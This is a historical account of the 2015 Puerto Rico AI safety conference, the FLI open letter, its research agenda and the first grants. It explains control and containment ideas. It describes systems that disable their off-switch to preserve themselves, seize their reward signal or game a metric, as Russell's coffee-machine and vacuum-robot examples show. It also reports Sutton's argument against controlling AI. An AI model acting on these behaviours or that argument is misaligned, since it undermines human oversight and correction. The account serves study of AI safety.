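| Saturday morning | Overview of law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future | Ryan Calo, Erik Brynjolfsson, Richard Sutton, Stuart Russell |
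| Saturday afternoon | Economic effects | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Sunday morning | Human-level AI: how and when | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Sunday afternoon | Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

Saturday afternoon was devoted to jobs and wages, which even guests who considered the intelligence explosion science fiction could discuss without risk of looking foolish. The organisers asked Sunday morning's speakers and panel to discuss only whether and when human-level AI would come, and to leave its goals, ethics and consequences until four o'clock. AI researchers like to talk about how to build things, and several in the room expected to succeed in building human-level AI within their lifetimes.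 By the afternoon, the question of what would follow therefore arose from their own forecasts. This is an inference from the timetable, but the instruction to defer those questions makes it fairly safe.

Everyone heard the case for concern within three hours of the start, in Russell's talk on the first morning. But they heard it from the co-author of the standard AI textbook, as one of four overview themes, and more than a day before Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke.

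The economists raised a concern that did not depend on believing in superintelligence. Brynjolfsson (2015), in *AI and Economics*, recalled that as late as 2004 people had considered fine motor control, complex communication and unstructured problem solving uniquely human, then described machines' progress in all three. He argued that digital technology makes the economy bigger, but that no economic law guarantees most people a share of the gain. He expected skilled workers to gain relative to other workers, capital relative to labour, and a few superstars relative to everyone else. Osborne and Frey, in *The Future of Employment*, pointed to legal work, where software was already taking over document review.

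Monday's session was the most practical, and it offered problems worth studying even to guests who had disliked Sunday afternoon. According to the programme, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than receive thanks for the lives saved. Greene, in *Human Morality*, asked which kind of moral thinking people should put into AI systems and which kind they should use to govern those systems.

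### Russell's talk

Thirteen of the seventeen speakers allowed FLI to post their slides or text. Russell began *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* by asking why anyone does AI. His first answer was to create intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better". He then replaced that answer with two others, to understand human intelligence and to increase the benefits that flow from it. The change matters because making systems more capable always serves the original goal but may defeat the goal of increasing benefits.

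Much of Russell's lecture repeated what he had written for Edge, including the point about omitted variables and the story of Rutherford and Szilard. He also rejected arguments that he thought had discredited the subject. The *Harvard Business Review* had predicted in 2014 that machines would have a higher IQ than 90% of Americans by 2025. Russell replied that machines do not have an IQ, because they develop several narrow abilities first and general intelligence later. He also disagreed that superintelligence was imminent and that the danger required armies of robots.

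The more important part for a technical audience was a list of possible ways to keep a very capable system safe. The first was containment, which means sealing the system off or allowing it only to answer questions. Russell doubted this would be enough, because a system has to choose which calculations to carry out to answer a hard question, and anything that chooses well may already be an agent with its own aims.

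A second approach was to have one superintelligent system check the design of another before anyone switches it on. This works if checking is easier than deciding, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Russell left open whether that holds for agents. If verifying a system that makes decisions of quality *X* is as hard as making them, the checker has to be as capable as the system it checks, and so needs checking too.

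The third was a formal theory of agents that would let researchers prove whether an agent really has a given goal, and whether it could ever change that goal or prevent others from changing it.

Value alignment took up the most space. Russell proposed theorems of "probably approximately aligned learning", named after the standard machine-learning idea of probably approximately correct learning. A typical guarantee there is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule a program has learned is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. More examples allow smaller values of δ and ε. A guarantee for alignment would presumably set a similar limit on how much worse off people are when a machine acts on objectives it has inferred from their behaviour. It would be harder to prove, because people's behaviour isn't labelled with their values the way pictures in a training set are labelled with what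 they show.

Russell also mentioned a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine would learn a reward function for itself and the people around it. The function would be chosen so that the Nash equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone) are the best outcomes for the people. The example with ten units of a resource covers only one case, and he also wanted a general account of how the loss to people depends on the machine's intelligence and the error in its estimate of what they want.

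None of this was a result yet, but the audience knew learning theory, verification and game theory, and a doctoral student could begin work on several of these questions the following week. Russell ended by warning that the AI community "may be running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history". Later that spring, he gave a public lecture under the same title in Cambridge (Krakovna, 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*).

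### How soon, and how fast

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning, gave the most explicit forecast. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He told the audience to take the possibility of human-level AI into account in their career plans.

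In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, addressed the slightly different question of how long the fundamental research problems would take to solve. He answered "no way" for five years or less, gave a small possibility for five to ten, and put the chance above 50% for ten to twenty.

FLI later wrote, in an introduction to AI risk that the news agency Pressenza reprinted, that most AI researchers at the conference had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The introduction doesn't give the number of people asked, the wording of the question or the spread of the answers, so the claim can't be treated as a poll of the conference, let alone of the field. The guess is still believable, since it is later than Sutton's median and George's estimate. It also fits the surveys Bostrom showed on Sunday in *The Road Ahead*, which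 had a combined median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

The individual predictions were not very reliable either. Sutton extrapolated a trend in computer Go and predicted that a computer would be world champion in 2025. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Two of DeepMind's leaders, Hassabis and Legg, were at the conference.

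More unusually, Sutton objected to the whole idea of control. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will, and complained that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He argued that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries, so people should give up their sense of entitlement, share power, and build legal and political institutions that make this go well. The criticism has some force against containment, which assumes a system that would like to get out. It has less force against value alignment, because a machine that wants what people want is not working against its will. Sutton's alternative also relies on more powerful beings respecting institutions that people set up, which seems to require the kind of alignment he hoped to do without.

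George accepted that superhuman AI was possible but not that it would improve itself without limit. He cited the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose *X* is some fact about the world, *Y* is the data a machine has collected, and *Z* is anything the machine computes from *Y* alone. Then *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Going over the same data again cannot add information about the world. A machine that knew nothing of gravity, he said, would still have to wait to learn that the earth takes 365 days to go round the sun.

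The theorem is correct, but it sets a looser limit than George suggested. It doesn't cover what could still be worked out from existing data, and a good theory can save a great deal of waiting. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss used about six weeks of observations to calculate the orbit of Ceres, which takes more than four and a half years. He had Kepler's laws, though, and George's imagined machine did not. So the argument is a good reason to doubt an explosion within hours in any field that depends on slow experiments. It is not much comfort about objectives, since a machine can competently pursue a bad objective without an explosion.

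Mitchell's talk, *Raising a Computer*, described NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010 and had gathered about 90 million candidate beliefs. He argued that strong AI would come from machines that learn many things over years, in stages, as children do. His plan for NELL's later stages included goals and self-directed activity, a Twitter account and eventually a robot body. The conference was about how to avoid the pitfalls of AI, but his slides did not discuss risk or raise safety questions about these plans.

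### The Sunday afternoon session

The intelligence explosion session brought together people who had rarely shared a platform. Legg and Shanahan sat on the panel with Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and retired computer scientist whose 1993 essay predicted the end of "the human era". George, who had argued against an explosion that morning, was not among the listed panellists. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also spoke but posted no slides. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) focused on his presence at what it called an AI ethics conference.

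Bostrom spent part of his time on what the field needed: safety experts whom companies could hire, AI projects aware enough of the risk to want to hire them, and enough order for outsiders to tell good work from bad. These are close to the conditions for academic legitimacy. His list of research groups needed within two years included FHI, MIRI and CSER, followed by "Berkeley?" and "MIT/Harvard?". Russell's centre at Berkeley opened nineteen months after the conference.

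Selman explained why better machine perception had changed so many researchers' minds since the AAAI panel. For decades, researchers had built programs for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply perception. As perception began to work, they could suddenly apply those older techniques in the real world. He added that the success of neural networks had surprised many machine learning researchers, who had given up on them.

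But Selman saw no consensus on what to do. Biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had faced immediate risks from particular experiments, which they could contain or ban. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, he thought, but they could hardly restrict face recognition or autonomous navigation, which have many harmless uses. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate program to monitor a system as it runs. Wired complained that Asilomar had produced a much more concrete result than Puerto Rico. Selman's comparison explains much of the difference, since the researchers in San Juan had no particular experiment to stop.

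Tallinn asked people who worked on existential risk to write code and build formal models, so that nobody could mistake their arguments for "post-modernist babbling". He asked AI researchers to drop weak replies, especially the claim that people have always predicted the end of the world. He argued that this reply groups religious prophets with the Manhattan Project physicists who calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The comparison with the physicists is fair but limited, because they had equations for the reaction they feared, and in 2015 nobody had the equivalent for superintelligence.

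He also borrowed Russell's example of a self-driving car told only to reach its destination as fast as possible. The car would arrive with its passengers covered in vomit and police helicopters behind it. Adding the speed limit to its instructions would not help much, because the car would still accelerate and brake as hard as it could.

### What participants said had changed

In July 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he had arrived expecting to argue with people who denied that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. He instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", and he called the conference the turning point for the subject. Soares published this the day before a MIRI fundraiser, in a post that thanked past donors for making the breakthrough possible. His surprise may well have been genuine, but the consensus he described was modest enough that someone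 who expected human-level AI in the next century could have joined it.

Conn, speaking for FLI, similarly said that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose centre had helped run the event, thought in February that it might be a pivotal moment for AI. All three worked for organisations that stood to gain if the meeting had succeeded.

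The signatures are the firmest evidence in these accounts, but they may not show that anyone changed their mind in San Juan. With a day of the programme left, Tallinn thanked the many people in his audience who had already signed. His text also describes an essay from July 2014 as having appeared "earlier this year", so he probably wrote much of it before the conference began. Unless he added the thanks later, some guests had signed before hearing any of the talks.

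Selman's account suggests another reason for caution, because if many AI researchers had already changed their minds, Soares may only have learned in San Juan of a shift that happened earlier. The most hostile researchers would also presumably have declined an invitation to spend a holiday weekend on the subject. FLI published no poll of opinion from before and after the meeting, so nobody can distinguish the people it persuaded from those who already agreed and only met each other there.

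The introductions also helped lead to Russell and Selman becoming official research advisers to MIRI by July. They had helped plan the conference, so they presumably already took AI risk seriously, but they were now willing to be publicly associated with MIRI.

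## January 2015: the open letter and its research agenda

On 11 January 2015, six days after the Puerto Rico conference ended, FLI published the open letter that many of the conference's guests had signed. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on FLI's website that day, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the full text. The page that now holds the letter and its signatures, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), wrongly gives the publication date as 28 October 2015. FLI seems to have moved the letter to a new web address that year, and the date may come from the move.

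The letter is four paragraphs long. It came with a twelve-page document of the same title, which Russell drafted with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at FHI. People signed the letter, but nearly everything that could be read as a position on AI risk is in the attached document.

### One mention of pitfalls

According to the first paragraph of the open letter, AI researchers had concentrated for about twenty years on building agents that perceive and act, and methods shared with statistics, economics and neuroscience had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification and driverless cars. According to the second paragraph, even small improvements were now worth large sums of money, which attracted more investment.

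The signatories hint at danger only at the end of that paragraph, where they say it is important to study how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They don't say what the pitfalls are. The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter.

One sentence in the letter comes almost word for word from the 2014 op-ed with Hawking, which also called everything civilisation has to offer a product of human intelligence. The letter repeats the op-ed's hope of ending disease and poverty, but leaves out its hope of ending war and its warning that the arrival of AI might be the last event in human history.

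In the letter's third paragraph, the signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They don't name a sum of money or a deadline, and they don't ask anyone to slow down or regulate AI. In the last paragraph, they add that there are concrete problems to work on today.

The letter includes Russell's argument about objectives, but very briefly. The signatories observe that AI research had so far focused on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose, which is his complaint that the field takes the objective as given from outside. Someone who had read his comment on Edge.org would recognise the argument, but anyone else could take the letter as a call for reliable software.

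Bloomberg reported in February that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided coverage was maligning their field. The letter could serve both groups because it is about what to study and leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Even a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at zero could sign it because they wanted self-driving cars and trading programs to behave as intended.

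Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, an early signatory, held roughly the second view. In *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, an article for The Conversation, he explained the letter sympathetically but wrote that AI capable of threatening society was probably still some way off. He noted that researchers had spent the last 30 or 40 years predicting it would arrive in another 30 or 40 years. He thought climate change needed attention sooner.

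Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quoted a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander about AI risk sceptics and believers. Both camps, he said, thought that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and they differed only in which point they stressed. That description fits the open letter, but it leaves out a real disagreement about whether a couple of people would be enough.

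### The attached document: economics, law and ethics

The research agenda is far more specific than the letter. In the January version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities and stressed that their list was only a set of examples. A revised version appeared at the end of the year in AAAI's *AI Magazine* and went online separately as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

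The short-term half begins with economic questions, including which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and whether measures such as GDP per person still capture how well people are doing in a heavily automated economy. The drafters' most unusual question is what makes groups of people who do not need to work flourish, given that unemployment tends to bring unhappiness and isolation. Examples of such groups range from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar.

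The legal and ethical questions are also fairly near-term. One is whether an autonomous car should cause expensive damage to avoid a small chance of injuring someone. Another is whether governments that want to ban autonomous weapons can define autonomy precisely enough to enforce the ban. The document also covers privacy, carmakers' liability and the professional duties of computer scientists. Lawyers and economists were already working on much of this, and a signatory could support it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

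The long-term half of the agenda deals only with computer science and has no counterpart to the short-term sections on economics and law. The drafters therefore treated the distant danger as a technical problem, and their long-term priorities leave out the question of who should own or govern a very capable system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, placed many of its proposals under the 2015 priorities. One of its main concerns was how an AI system should serve several parties at once, and the closest match it listed was the short-term section on law and ethics.

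To justify long-term research, the drafters repeated Russell's point from Edge.org that the probability need not be high, and added that homeowners buy fire insurance on the same reasoning. The comparison supports the "modest investment" they asked for, but it can't be used to work out how much to spend, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody had a comparable figure for superintelligence.

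### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science section sorts the ways an AI system can go wrong into four areas, and the long-term half covers the same four for much more capable systems.

**Verification** means proving that a system has certain stated properties, or in the document's words, "Did I build the system right?" Programmers could already do this for some ordinary software. The document gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that its developers had checked mathematically against a specification. But seL4 runs on a machine whose workings are fully known, whereas a robot acts in a world its designers only partly know. A theorem about a robot therefore takes the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". For a self-driving car, φ might be that its sensors detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, and ψ that it never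 hits one.

Systems that learn are harder still. Learning theory offers guarantees of the "probably approximately correct" kind that Russell had mentioned in San Juan, but Russell and his co-drafters complained that these require far too many examples. In one textbook version, a program that picks a rule fitting all its examples from a set of |H| possible rules needs about (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε. For a small neural network with a million on-off weights, |H| is 2 to the power of a million, so being 99% sure that it errs in at most one case in a hundred requires about 69 million examples. For one error in a million cases, closer to what a car would need, it requires about 690 billion. Even then, the guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the examples, so it would not cover the first snowfall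 for a car that learned in California.

The long-term verification problem is how to check a system that rewrites itself. Suppose program A must verify a successor, B, before building it, and B will act only on what it can prove. A would have to prove that whatever B proves is true. If B reasons by the same rules as A, that proof would also show that A's own rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove this about itself. A can still verify a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. The drafters wrote that it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this problem.

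**Validity** concerns the unwanted behaviour of a system that meets its formal requirements: "Did I build the right system?" In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its container. If there are 5 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that cleans it up and stops collects 5 grams. A robot that then tips the dirt out and cleans it up again ten times collects 55. A proof that this robot maximizes the dirt it collects would be correct, but the robot would still be useless to its owner, because the designer should have rewarded a clean floor.

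A verified system can fail because the theorem's assumption φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. More proof does not help with a wrong ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

The long-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covers Russell's value alignment problem under that name. Its example is a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal translation would be far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly because legislators write laws expecting people to apply them flexibly. Rewarding a system for good results is also risky because a sufficiently capable system may take control of the reward signal. The paper suggests inverse reinforcement learning as one possible answer. It also lists as an open question whether a concept that a machine has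 learned from ordinary cases will still mean the same thing in radically new ones, a subject on which little work existed.

**Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. In the short term this is mostly ordinary computer security, such as eliminating the kind of flaw behind the Heartbleed bug of 2014, though the drafters thought attackers would probably use AI too. In the long term it also covers attacks "from within", where people need protection from the AI system itself. The drafters proposed research on secure containers for such systems. Russell had doubted in San Juan that containment would be enough, and the drafters were also cautious. They suggested that if no container can hold every possible system, engineers might design a particular system and its container together.

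**Control** is people's ability to correct a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). One short-term problem is how a self-driving car should hand the wheel back to a driver who may not be paying attention. The long-term problem is that a system may try to preserve itself, as Russell had described on Edge.org. The document calls a system that does not resist correction "corrigible" and suggests that a suitable utility function might produce one.

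Russell's coffee machine scores 1 for the coffee and 0 if someone switches it off first. Suppose its designers raise the score for being switched off to 1. If the machine leaves the switch alone and is switched off with probability *p*, its expected score is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 1 = 1, the same as if it disabled the switch, so it gains nothing by interfering. But the score for being switched off has to be exactly 1. If it is lower, the machine still does better by disabling the switch, and if it is higher, the machine does best by provoking someone into using it. Even at exactly 1, the machine has no reason to repair a switch that breaks. MIRI researchers had examined schemes of this sort in *Corrigibility*, a paper the document cites, and had found none that was fully satisfactory.

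### MIRI and Bostrom in the references

Of the 95 references in the January version, eight, including *Corrigibility*, are to papers that MIRI published or its researchers co-wrote. Six of those eight are technical reports that MIRI issued itself. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is cited six times, on topics from containment to systems that tamper with their own reward. All these citations are in the long-term half.

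A year earlier, most AI researchers would have had no reason to read a MIRI report. The research agenda now cited MIRI's reports alongside established work. Its paragraph on the foundations of reasoning cites MIRI on decision theory and logical uncertainty, together with Horvitz, Russell and the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and describes the topics as deeply linked. Just before the conclusion, the agenda names MIRI as a group whose approaches other researchers could "extend or critique". The mention of critique mattered because few computer scientists had thought MIRI's work worth criticising in print.

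MIRI and FHI were involved in this introduction, since Dewey worked at FHI and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave feedback on the draft. But Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman also gave feedback, and the references stayed in, even when AAAI's own magazine printed the document. A doctoral student can learn from a citation that it is acceptable for a computer scientist to cite the paper, though not whether the paper is good.

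### Who signed

CSER counted over 70 signatures on the first day. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) mentioned hundreds. The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015), from the same winter, reported over 6,000. When AI Magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the number at nearly 7,000. FLI's page now shows 11,251, although its text still refers to "over 8,000".

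Anyone could sign the letter online, so the large number of signatures is weak evidence of academic legitimacy. According to the editor of AI Magazine, the signatories included artists, filmmakers, futurists and health-care workers. Their support is evidence of public interest, but not of what the AI profession thought.

AI Magazine printed the names and posts of about 110 of the first signatories. Many held positions with a say in what the field counts as proper research. Besides Dietterich and Rossi, they included Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the coordinating committee of Europe's AI societies, and Alan Mackworth, who, like Horvitz and Mitchell, was a past president of AAAI. Moshe Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main computing society, and Dan Roth edited the *Journal of AI Research*. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded the *Journal of Machine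 Learning Research*.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most responsible for the revival of neural networks, also signed the letter. So did Norvig, Etzioni, the three founders of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft. Neither Microsoft nor Facebook, where LeCun ran the AI laboratory, was on the participant list in Puerto Rico.

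The signatories were not a random sample of the profession. Roughly a fifth of the early ones worked for or had helped to found MIRI, FHI, CSER or FLI. Some well-known sceptics are missing from the printed names, including Andrew Ng, who had moved to Baidu, and Rodney Brooks.

The AI researchers' signatures also countered the objection that Hawking might not know enough about AI to warn about it. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) questioned how much the prestigious commentators of these years knew about AI. That doubt applies to Hawking and Musk, who both signed the letter, but not to Hinton or the president of AAAI.

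### "Experts pledge to rein in AI research"

Reporters nevertheless mentioned Hawking and Musk first. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* names them in its opening sentence and ends with Hawking's remark from December about the end of the human race. The letter contains no pledge, and its signatories wanted more AI research of a certain kind, so the headline nearly reverses the letter's meaning. In CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave humanity, though he put it decades away.

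Some reports were more sober. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed indiscriminate weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control as subjects for research. It mistakenly attributed these subjects to the letter instead of the attached document, but this error was minor compared with the other two.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked the BBC and CNET for not interviewing anyone involved in the letter, and included interviews with two people who were. Selman said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. Superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people might try to define the problem, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects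 of some cosmic disaster.

Selman also doubted that there would be a sudden explosion of intelligence. He said that people who had worked in AI for decades knew that more computing power often helps surprisingly little. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. This is a good argument against the idea that a system could solve anything by acquiring more hardware. It is weaker if the system finds a better method or needs only approximate answers, which are usually enough for people.

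Selman worried instead about systems that receive a fairly general goal and then achieve it in a way nobody expected. This is the same problem as in the vacuum cleaner example and Russell's comment on Edge.org, although Selman and Russell disagreed about how urgent the extreme case was.

Krakovna, speaking for FLI, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She said that FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". Her complaint was reasonable, though FLI had included superintelligence in the attached document and listed Hawking and Musk among the signatories. Popular Science had to add an update soon after publication because Musk had just promised FLI $10 million for research. The magazine admitted that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence.

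### What a signature meant

Signing the letter committed a researcher to very little. Hardly anyone would deny that AI systems must do what people want, so agreeing with that statement reveals little about a signatory. The letter cites the attached document only as a source of examples. The first signatories can't have endorsed the document's final wording, because the surviving January version was last updated twelve days after the letter came out.

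Several signatories made their doubts public. LeCun wrote in a half-joking Facebook post that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). Etzioni later surveyed AI researchers to refute Bostrom, according to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

A small poll that winter suggests that their combination of views was common. The University of Georgia's AI institute, which called the letter "rather modest", emailed questions to its students, staff and alumni and received a little over 70 replies. Of these, 68% did not believe that AI would ever seriously threaten human existence, but 66% thought it worthwhile to fund research into its possible harms to society, so at least a third of the respondents held both views. Among the eleven current and former faculty members,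 nine held the first view and seven the second, so at least five held both. People who held both views could have signed the letter without changing their minds. The institute itself called the poll unscientific, though, and "harms to society" covers much more than superintelligence.

Signing the letter still carried some risk to a professor's reputation. FLI was open about its purpose, and the University of Washington's announcement introduced it as an organisation that sought to reduce existential risks and was concentrating on human-level AI. Professors who signed were willing to appear in public next to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which many would probably have avoided a few years earlier. In the revised version of the research agenda, Russell and colleagues added that critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they vigorously contested.

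The letter is good evidence that leading AI researchers now accepted work on the behaviour of very capable systems as part of their field, but poor evidence that they expected such systems to be dangerous. Academic legitimacy depends mainly on that acceptance, and a letter that made stronger claims about danger would almost certainly have lost some of the signatories who made this one valuable. The AAAI panel had also favoured some research in 2009, but it produced no comparable list of problems. Unlike the letter, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement explicitly named extinction, and by then Selman was willing to sign that too.

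## 2015: grants, workshops and journals

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published the open letter, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the announcement, in which Musk gave the letter as the reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk was already involved in AI safety. He had spoken in San Juan, signed the letter himself and, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed the gift, was an adviser to that centre. Because leading researchers had signed the letter, he could now fund work that their profession had apparently asked for, whereas a year earlier he could only have given the money to a few small groups outside the profession.

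The gift also tested the signatories, because a grant would commit their students and their own working time for up to three years, whereas signing had taken a few minutes.

### The grant competition

FLI invited proposals the same month. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) said the first round would distribute about $6 million, in project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and larger grants for research centres. The overview was blunter than the letter and restored the op-ed's line that human-level AI would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last.

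Projects were eligible for FLI grants if they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities, but it also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be first steps. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject. FLI wanted to fund work that the National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA and companies would not.

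Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March. A panel chose the best, and those applicants wrote full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, as they would for a US government agency, and a panel of scientists ranked them in late June. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 300 applicants, who asked for $105 million in total, and 16 reviewers. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, about one for every eight applicants.

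Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly because of a condition on Musk's money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years, which made short projects awkward to fund. For example, if $1 million went to one-year projects, only $1 million of the first year's money would remain for three-year projects. Those would cost another $1 million in each later year, leaving $2 million of the $6 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's money removed this difficulty, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

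Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for eleven proposals in the first stage. Ten of them advanced to the second stage and four won grants, according to a review Open Philanthropy wrote a year and a half into the projects. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions, though it had found fewer very strong proposals in the first stage than FLI had led it to expect.

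### Who got the money

FLI has given the total as $7.1 million, "about $7 million" and $6.5 million in different places. The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. The table groups them by subject, which involves some judgement, since a study of trading programs, for instance, could count as economics or computer science.

| Subject | Awards | Amount | Share | Share FLI had expected |
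|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 23 | $3.81 million | 57% | 50% |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1.79 million | 27% | 20% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 5 | $0.66 million | 10% | 15% |
| Education and meetings | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% | 15% |

Twenty-nine of the 37 lead recipients were at universities, including five at Stanford. The recipients included the president of AAAI (Dietterich), a past president of AAAI (Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon) and the president of IJCAI (Rossi). Doctoral students who wanted to work on AI safety could now find supervisors with grants for it in several well-known departments.

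The older risk organisations also did well. Seven recipients worked for MIRI or FHI or were MIRI associates, and they received $2.2 million, a third of the total, mostly because of one large award to Bostrom. At least nine of the 37 recipients had attended the San Juan conference, which Russell, Rossi and Selman had helped to plan. Russell had also helped to write the research agenda on which FLI based the competition, and he won the largest project grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed several ties of its own, including an analyst who had previously run MIRI. The field was so small that reviewers who knew the subject would nearly always know the applicants. The funding still looks less insular than it was before 2015, because most of the money went to people with no post at a risk organisation.

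### Four of the projects

Bostrom's award of $1.5 million was more than four times the size of any other. It paid for a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which FHI and CSER ran jointly. The January research agenda had treated the long-term danger as a problem for computer scientists, and FLI used the centre grant to cover the political side. It wanted to know which policies governments or companies might adopt, how strict they should be, and whether anyone could verify compliance. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI, though the others were small. In a 2016 report, one of the centre's early products, Bostrom argued that publishing AI research openly does mostly good in the near term, but could later make a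 race between developers closer and leave the leader less time for safety.

Owain Evans, by then at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning that Russell had acknowledged, namely that people often act against their own values. Suppose someone values a salad at 15 and a doughnut at 10, but divides the value of anything *d* minutes away by 1 + *d*. When the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the salad bar four, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the salad 15/5 = 3, so they set out for the salad. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the salad, a minute further on, only 15/2 = 7.5, so they buy the doughnut. A program that assumes people choose consistently would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans and two colleagues built a model that allows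 for such lapses. They also found that people who watched the same choices explained them in a similar way.

Percy Liang of Stanford was one of the machine-learning professors who were new to the subject. He had mainly studied how computers interpret language. He received $255,160 to study systems that can detect when their assumptions have failed. In his proposal, which is included in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he complained that existing systems "happily continue to predict and act" on inputs unlike anything in their training.

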